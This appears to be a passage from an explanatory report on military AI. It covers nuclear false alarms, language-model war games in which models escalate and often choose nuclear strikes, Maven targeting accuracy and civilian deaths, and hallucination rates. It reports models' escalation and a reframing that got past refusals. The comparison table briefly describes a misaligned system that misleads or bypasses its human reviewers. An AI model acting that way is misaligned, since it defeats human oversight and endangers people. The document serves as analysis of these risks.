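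The result also depends heavily on the chance of an attack. In a severe crisis, that chance might rise to one in 1,000 on a given day, and a single alarm would then be real about 91% of the time. But a crisis also brings cyberattacks, jamming and conventional missile launches. If these raised the rate of false alarms to one day in 100, only about 9% of alarms would be real. No sensor can measure the chance that another government will attack today, so someone has to judge it from the political situation.

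Testing can't settle the matter either. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 82 years without a false alarm to show that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 10,000. They can replay old recordings or simulate thousands of days, but the result then depends on how accurately they simulate a crisis that nobody has experienced.

### Could AI expose false alarms?

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning, like its critics, point out that faulty equipment has caused several false alarms. They argue that better equipment might prevent the next one. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi adds that AI could look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings and warn operators that the sensor is broken. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation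 Unit has also announced plans for technology to find connections analysts might miss between satellite, radar and intelligence data.

Better warning could also give leaders more time to decide. Hays suggests that if AI made the evidence clearer sooner, more people could discuss it for longer before the president had to choose. Depp and Scharre argue that better detection, along with forces that can survive a first strike, would strengthen deterrence and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

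These benefits are plausible. In the invented example, if AI cut false alarms by nine-tenths, there would be one about every 270 years, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1% to 9%. But officers might then serve for decades without seeing the system make a mistake. When an alarm came, they might be nearly certain that it was real, although it would still be false 91% of the time. Officers today have good reason to doubt an alarm, because every past warning of a nuclear attack has been wrong.

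Depp and Scharre concede to the critics that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Petrov used, and that automated systems could pass false alarms up the chain of command. They also accept that a human in the loop isn't enough, citing automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns.

Their remedies concern how people use the software. For example, a program that detects missiles being fueled should report "fueling", which is what it has observed. Reporting "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that may be wrong, and an analyst may not think to look for another explanation. They also ask how much of the raw data a person should have to see. The Pentagon would need to answer that before it could know whether its human-in-the-loop policy provides a real check.

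The case for AI is strongest where its output leads officers to recheck the data, as when a program flags a broken sensor, rather than to act, as when it reports an attack. Flagging sensors also carries risk, because a program that wrongly flagged a working one could cause officers to miss a real attack. But a country with submarines at sea can still retaliate after a late warning, while it can't undo a launch based on a false one.

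### Automated threats

Another argument for automation does not depend on accuracy. A nuclear-armed country may not believe a threat against it, because carrying out the threat would invite a devastating reply. If a machine would carry out the threat automatically, the leader who made it might have no chance to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that this could make nuclear threats more effective.

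A survey experiment tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible to British members of parliament and the general public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, if they defend Estonia. Participants found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when an automated system would carry it out. A survey can't show what a government would do in a real crisis, but the result gives an aggressive state a possible reason to build such a system.

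Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch systems "incredibly dangerous" and don't recommend them. The threat is believable because nobody can stop the machine, but this also makes it dangerous, since nobody could do what Petrov did. A leader could secretly keep an off switch, but the threat would lose its credibility if the other side found out.

A system for making threats could also be more prone to error than Perimeter. Perimeter looks for nuclear explosions, which leave clear physical traces. A machine meant to punish NATO for helping Estonia would have to recognise help. It might have to decide whether a weapons delivery or a surveillance flight near the border counts, and its designers would have no earlier cases to base the rule on.

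A few American analysts want an automated system for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack. Depp and Scharre reject the idea and would rather make American forces better able to survive a first strike, so that an enemy would expect retaliation without the United States having to trust an algorithm to order it.

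## What do war games played by language models show?

Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises often escalate, and some use nuclear weapons. Researchers have also found that models give different answers when presented with the same crisis repeatedly, and that their choices differ from those of human experts. Only the inconsistency is plainly a form of unreliability, though press reports tend to treat all three findings as the same problem. A model that escalates may do so predictably, perhaps because the game rewards it, and a model that differs from experts may be right. The games are weak evidence of what a model would recommend in a real crisis, but they do show that one answer from a model is a poor guide to its next answer to the same question.

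### Eight nations run by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations over 14 days. In each simulation, one of five models ran all eight nations: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat or GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each model played ten simulations from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and no conflict.

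The researchers scored actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1–0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% for GPT-4-Base.

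The escalation score counts posturing as well as violence. When the game began without a conflict, GPT-4 took no violent action in any of its ten runs, but its average score was still positive, at 9.8, because one act of posturing cancels out two acts of de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues call the results an illustrative proof of concept.

### Models compared with experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to language models and to 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. The teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then decide how to respond after it misfires and causes Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games, simulating a team of six people in each. The researchers compared how often the experts and the models chose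 each of 21 actions.

GPT-3.5 didn't differ significantly from the experts on 16 of the actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts. The models weren't always more aggressive. All three were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. The experts were often aggressive too. Of the expert teams that acted aggressively in the first round, 94% did so again in the second, compared with 98–100% for the models. After a de-escalatory first round, 65% of expert teams turned aggressive, compared with 73–86% for the models.

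Disagreeing with experts isn't an error in itself, particularly in a game designed to have no best move. The models made a clearer mistake in imitating people. Describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what a team did. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants these models to stand in for people in a war game, but it doesn't show that the models' own advice would be bad.

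### Different answers to the same crisis

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, adapted the Taiwan crisis and let five models write their own recommendations. They ran 20 simulations per model and collected 20 answers to the same prompt in each. Software scored each pair of answers for inconsistency, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning produced 0.37. The researchers took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning, and all five models showed inconsistency of that kind.

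Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. But even at a temperature of zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning led to different advice.

Two answers can get a high inconsistency score even when both are fairly cautious. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a hotline to China, $200 million for automated ship defences and permission to use non-lethal force. A human adviser might have offered either.

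In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 multiple-choice scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt five times to each of eight models. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

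When the same model answered each escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched on only 43% of prompts. A rate that low can come from a fairly consistent model, since one that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give that answer five times in a row only about 44% of the time. It is more worrying that on 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others, which an officer who asked only once could not detect.

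These results support premise 1 of the unreliability argument, that the systems make errors which are hard to predict. Even without an agreed right answer, a recommendation that depends on chance is a poor basis for a decision. Asking a model the same question several times would reveal disagreement among its answers, but not whether the usual answer was wise. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, though only in 1.9% of its answers.

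### Payne's nuclear crises

The most widely reported of these experiments is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne recorded how far each model escalated.

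In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

The rules of Payne's game partly explain the models' behavior. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game, so a model that made a concession would usually lose territory. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline against other models, largely because it held back. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) is typical of the headlines that followed. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*,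 note that other coverage called such systems "bloodthirsty".

The rules also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and objects that the totals for each model include them. The objection is right about all-out nuclear war, because two of the three times a model reached it were accidents. But accidents affected only about 7% of moves, so they are unlikely to explain most of the tactical nuclear use.

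Payne anticipated the objection that his Cold War setting had primed the models. He replies that models trained on human writing need some recognisable context, that each model played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently with identical briefings. This is a good answer to the claim that the briefings dictated every move, but it doesn't rule out that the scoring rules, which were the same for all three models, made them so ready to use nuclear weapons. Some of the models' "personalities" may come from the briefings. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" and quotes its remarks about its unpredictable image, but the briefing had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase.

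### One model in different games

A later experiment made the reward for escalating even stronger. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to choose the last move in a contest between two invented countries. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win, and that a nuclear launch would bring immediate victory without retaliation. Touchent tested three versions of the contest in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination, and measured how often the models chose to launch.

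GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results show how much depends on the design:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Avoid losing before time runs out | 100% of games |
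| Touchent | Choose a final move when launching guarantees victory | 93–100% of answers, depending on the version and language |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions. But a 2% chance per turn would add up to only about 20% over 11 turns, the average length of Payne's games with deadlines. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the tasks and settings. So "GPT-5.2 escalates" is a useful description of the model only if the game is described too.

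### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to a prompt can affect the results as much as the choice of model. In the version of Touchent's contest where Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, the model launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. In the Taiwan game, Lamparth and colleagues found that adding the president's priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis.

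Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This sensitivity is not necessarily a fault, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and good advice might differ between them.

Users can also exploit this sensitivity to reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the eight-nation experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, using ten runs for each setting. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are "premature".

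These results weaken the claim that models' tendency to escalate can't be corrected. They are less reassuring about reliability. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve escalation, other words could presumably increase it, and a hurried officer may not know which ones do. The experiment also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so it can't distinguish sensible restraint from giving in.

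### Where the tendency might come from

Training data may explain some of the escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models learn from scholarship on international relations, which focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down. Payne points to Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Fiction could have a similar effect, since a crisis that escalates makes a more exciting story than one that ends in quiet talks. But fiction could also encourage restraint. Touchent suggests that the Japanese results reflect a culture shaped by the atomic bombings, which includes films such as *Grave of the Fireflies*. None of these researchers tested their explanation by training a model on different text.

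### Playing a leader and advising one

Armed forces don't let chatbots choose moves in a crisis, and Payne says nobody proposes letting them make nuclear decisions. He defends his research as a way to explore how crises unfold and to prepare for AI's growing influence on human decisions. The games are relevant to that influence if a model that recommends nuclear threats as a player would also do so as a staff assistant. The model might not behave the same way in both roles. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. In that respect, a real request might get a safer response than the game did.

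Nothing real is at stake in a game. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, but there is no way to know what difference this made. Human players also know that nobody will die, so Lamparth's experts are a fair comparison for models in a game but an uncertain guide to what leaders would do in a war. That comparison is also limited, because it covers only 48 teams, one crisis, and models from 2024 or earlier. Jensen and colleagues had 380,000 answers from models but none from humans, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more consistent.

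The games also don't test for a type of error that has already occurred. In the case of the Chinese ship, the AI got a fact wrong, and people decided how to respond. A war game tests what a model recommends after reading a briefing, but not whether it could write an accurate one. Keating argues that the greater danger may be how people behave when they work with these systems, which a game between models can't measure.

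Experiments on how people respond to AI advice come closer. Kahn and colleagues tested how it affected West Point cadets who were identifying aircraft rather than managing a crisis. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the type of adviser made no difference to their donations. So a model's advice may impress people without changing what they do, at least in decisions about their own money and values. An officer with three minutes to decide and no other source to consult might react differently.

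Researchers could run a more direct test by giving the Taiwan crisis to teams of experts and randomly assigning each team a language model, a human adviser or no adviser. They could also vary whether the advice favoured escalation and whether it contained a factual error, then measure how often bad advice changed a team's decision and how often the team caught the error. This would test premises 2 and 3 together.

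Such an experiment would need many more teams than Lamparth's. With 48 teams split evenly between two types of adviser, researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams that escalated. They might need almost 400 teams in each group to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Cadets would be easier to recruit in those numbers than senior officials, but they have no experience advising a president.

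## Are the systems less accurate than people, and will better models settle the matter?

In the few comparisons the US military has made public, image-recognition software working alone was less accurate than trained analysts. Analysts did best when software flagged where to look. Those comparisons are several years old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But a more accurate system can still kill more people by mistake if armed forces use it to attack many more targets. Some causes of error, such as deception by an enemy, would remain however good the models became.

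### People make mistakes too

The best reply to the critics is that people also kill by mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down. In 1999 the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for an arms agency. On this view, critics have to show that armed forces make more errors with the software than without it, not just that the software makes errors.

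Some analysts expect the systems to make fewer errors than people. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, describes targeting without Maven as a manual process "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Software can also watch several video feeds at once, and may notice a civilian whom a tired analyst would miss, which could prevent a death.

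It is fair to compare the systems with people as long as the comparison covers the whole process. Software that finds trucks better than an analyst does may still be a poor substitute for a staff that spends a day investigating each target.

### What the comparisons found

In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the 18th Airborne Corps' work on AI targeting, described a recent test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reports that algorithms alone scored 44% and people alone about 85%. People scored above 95% when the algorithms showed them where to look. The work took about an hour instead of more than five, because an analyst no longer had to search 700 square kilometres.

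It is unclear whether these percentages measure the share of targets found or the share of labels that were correct. If they measure targets found, and the algorithms and the analysts missed targets independently, their pooled results would have included about 92% of the targets. The reported score was higher, so narrowing the search probably made the analysts themselves more accurate. This is the best public evidence for the defenders, but it comes from one test whose size the Army didn't give.

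The best-known figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. According to Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The DeepLearning.AI summary *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the training data consisted largely of desert scenes and that Maven did worse elsewhere.

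Maven alone was wrong 2.5 times as often as the analysts. That counts against letting it work alone, but it doesn't show that analysts do worse with Maven's help, and the 2021 test suggests they do better. There is also no human figure to compare with Maven's score in bad conditions. Fog obscures the view for analysts too, so their score may also have fallen.

Newer data exist, but they cover a different task, planning attacks. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and officers planned attacks in a simulated battle. In the second experiment, the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while officers took 16 minutes to produce three. The Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance", but a general involved in the experiment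 told TWZ that some of the options weren't fully viable. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day.

Software did much better in the third experiment. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the officers' plans, and that observers saw no hallucinations. But the Air Force compared the best software with typical human performance. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand. The experiment may not have tested the weakness that the previous one had exposed. A viable plan can also have the wrong target, such as a clinic.

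The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a newer comparison of Maven with analysts. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which develops Maven's image recognition, has written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them in Maven. Accreditation suggests that someone has tested the models, but it doesn't show how well they performed. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from SCSP, an American think tank that promotes faster adoption of AI, calls military computer vision mature and says the remaining problem is getting it into use, but outsiders can't check this assessment without current figures.

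The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that a traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture at an automated passport gate, while the objects his analysts look for fill a tiny fraction of a satellite image. Good results in everyday face recognition are therefore a poor guide to how well AI will find those objects.

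A correct detection can also lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm and later told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If Barakat is right, two civilians died because Maven outperformed the human observers.

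### The Somalia study

Shabibi's article, which The Intercept published with Airwars on 18 November 2026, is the first attempt to compare civilian deaths before and after Maven arrived in a war. The military introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, which cover alleged American strikes in the two years on each side of that date:

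| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine in 64 to just over 30 in 153, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

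Other changes could explain both increases. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more.

The timing also points to the change of rules. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports that Amnesty International found a surge in strikes in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in the rest of that year, more than in the previous five years combined. The "before" period therefore includes several months under the looser rules, so it is a poor baseline for either change.

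The counts are uncertain too. Airwars gives minimum figures, while US Africa Command has said that al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, has an interest in inventing civilian deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is right about Somalia, and it's a fair answer to anyone who claims that AI has already made war safer for civilians. But the comparison is too weak to show that Maven caused deaths or to rule out that it prevented some. The Army's 2021 test is some evidence of better accuracy, although only in finding objects.

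Maven was also much worse in 2017 than in later versions. According to Katrina Manson's history of the project, which Bot Mutiny cites, the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10%. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have done better there.

### Error rates and numbers of errors

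A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors:

number of errors = number of targets attacked × error rate

If an army attacks 100 targets with a 10% error rate, it makes ten mistakes. If software halves the error rate to 5% but lets the army attack 1,000 targets, the army makes 50 mistakes. The error rate would have to fall to 1% to keep the number at ten.

Probasco found that the 18th Airborne Corps, with a targeting cell of about 20 people, could match the output of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. The finding comes from exercises and measures efficiency rather than accuracy. Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to attack or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

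Language models have raised the pace further. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If the military attacked a constant share of those targets, the error rate would have to fall by 80% to keep the number of mistakes the same. Manson also said that the military was gradually losing its ability to cross-check the results.

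Whether the rate or the number of errors matters more depends on what the army would otherwise have done. If it would have attacked the same targets with worse information, a lower error rate saves lives. But if it would have left most of them alone, as Israel apparently did with junior fighters before October 2023, the extra attacks add deaths even when the software is very accurate. A defender can answer that more attacks may end a war sooner and save lives overall. That is possible, but accuracy tests can't confirm it because it is a claim about strategy.

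A staff that finds targets a hundred times more efficiently could also attack the same number as before and assign the spare analysts to checking each one. The technology allows this, but the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that it plans to use the efficiency to make more decisions instead.

### How often current models make things up

Language models have improved quickly, and the best recent measurements of hallucination come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), consists of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Models must answer from memory, without searching the web or consulting documents.

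The reported rates for leading models in late 2026 range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These numbers are easy to misread. A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as:

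hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know, among the questions it fails to get right. Correct answers aren't counted, so a model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%.

The company also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together these allow a fuller comparison, in which some figures are calculated and all are rounded:

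| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Chance that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

The last column, which leaves out partial answers, is the most useful for an officer who has just received an answer. Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly. Its hallucination rate is about 14 times Argon's, but its answers are wrong only about three times as often.

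Fable gives 31 more right answers than Argon per 100 questions, but also 10 more wrong ones. Argon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is surely true in targeting, but it may not be for a logistics clerk who can easily spot a mistake.

Progress over the past year has been large but uneven. In late 2025, The Decoder reported rates of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Google's rate has since fallen to 4%, but OpenAI's has fallen only to 59%. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis replaced some questions in October 2026. OpenAI's rate rose from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model did better on Artificial Analysis's overall index. An army that switched to the newer model would have a more capable system that was also more inclined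 to guess.

None of this gives an error rate for targeting, where models usually work from supplied documents and the main risk is misreading them.

### What better models would fix

Better models should reduce errors in tasks that have a right answer and for which developers can collect examples of it, such as translation and image recognition. If a collection of images is mostly deserts, for example, developers can add pictures of forests and cities. Soldiers told Probasco that a change in the weather had made one of Maven's algorithms less accurate, and that they worked with its developers to improve it quickly. Models can also check facts that people don't have time to check.

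An enemy's deception is harder to fix, because the enemy responds to each improvement. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, said that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, in Military Times). He thinks it works better in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. Iran's fixed bases may fit that description, so better recognition matters less there than accurate records.

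Checks against public sources could catch some outdated records, like the one at Minab, but no model can find a change that nobody has reported. Rare events such as the start of a nuclear war also remain difficult for models, because developers have no examples to train them on.

Better models tend to increase the tempo of attacks, which isn't a fault in the model, and they give reviewers less reason to stay alert. The result could still be safer if the error rate falls enough to outweigh the rise in attacks and the drop in reviewers' attention.

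### Is the objection temporary?

Many people in the industry treat unreliability as a problem that engineers will solve. Dario Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because today's models aren't reliable enough, which implies that later ones could be. Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination supports this view, since a model can in principle learn to answer "I don't know". Google's rate fell from 88% to 4%, which shows that a company can achieve much of this in practice. Manson told NPR (2026) that people involved had assured her they could control AI's capacity for error rather well, but she thought the claim "needs to be continually tested".

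Others consider the problem structural. Heidy Khlaaf, for example, regards hallucination as inherent in how the models work. A broader version of this view doesn't depend on that claim. In war, opponents look for weaknesses, conditions arise that no test anticipated, and armed forces are under pressure to turn every gain in accuracy into more speed. On this account, a model's peacetime test score will always overstate its reliability in war, and armed forces will keep using the model at the limit of what it can do.

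The temporary view is more convincing about particular tasks, and the structural view about the system as a whole. Software may eventually translate intercepted calls or recognise vehicles as well as people do, and critics who rely on Maven's 60% score may already be using an outdated figure. But a perfect translation and a perfect label can still support an attack on the wrong man, as Barisha may show. The pressure for speed comes from commanders and governments, so a better model won't remove it.

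The two views also imply different policies. If the objection is temporary, a government can permit each use once the software passes a suitable test, and repeat the test when the model changes. If it is structural, the government also has to limit how fast the military attacks and protect the time people need to check the software's output. A government unsure which view is right could do both, since it could later relax the limits with little harm done if the software turned out to need few checks. The limits would do more harm in a war against an equally fast enemy, which is the case armed forces worry about most.

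## How does the unreliability argument differ from arguments about autonomy and loss of control?

The unreliability argument is that military AI fails to do what its users want. It often appears with two other objections. The autonomy argument is that no machine should decide to kill a person, even a machine that never makes mistakes. The loss-of-control argument is that a capable system may pursue aims its operators didn't intend, and may do so very competently. Greater accuracy would answer only the unreliability argument. If critics mix the three, a more accurate model may weaken part of their case, or they may win a ban that doesn't cover the software that worried them.

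### Three tests

Three questions help to tell the objections apart:

1. Would the objection survive perfect accuracy, meaning that every factual judgement the system made was right?
2. Would it survive real human approval, by a person with the time to examine the evidence and the authority to refuse?
3. Does it grow or shrink as the system becomes more capable?

| Objection | With perfect accuracy | With real human approval | As capability rises | Remedy |
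|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Disappears | Shrinks, because reviewers catch some errors | Shrinks for any given task | Test each use, protect time for review, and restrict the system until it passes |
| Autonomy | Remains | Mostly disappears | Stays the same or grows | Ban machines that select and attack people |
| Loss of control | Remains | Shrinks, but the system might mislead the person or bypass them | Grows | Limit what any one system can reach, and check its aims |

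Unreliable and misaligned systems both fail to do what their users want, but for different reasons. An unreliable translation program translates the Arabic word for a grenade launcher's grip as "payment" by mistake. A misaligned one could translate the word correctly but would write something else to serve another aim.

In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026) argues almost entirely from unreliability. She expects AI in weapons to have the same problems as self-driving cars, including hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden until something goes wrong. Her argument would not apply to a weapon without those problems.

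The first test is harder to meet than it sounds, because a team can make mistakes even when its model is perfectly accurate. An officer may misread a correct warning or act on it too late. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces should focus less on the model's reliability and more on how well people and software work together. This is still an unreliability argument, because it would no longer apply if the whole team stopped making mistakes.

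### Should a machine decide to kill?

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, set out the autonomy argument in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He wrote that even if autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average, it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. In his view, a person has to make that decision and bear the moral weight of each death, which a machine can't do. If he is right, no level of technical performance can justify the weapons. His argument also applies to killing enemy soldiers, whereas the unreliability argument is mostly about civilians and other people who are not lawful targets.

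Many campaigners describe this as a matter of human dignity. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A Red Cross expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) says such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

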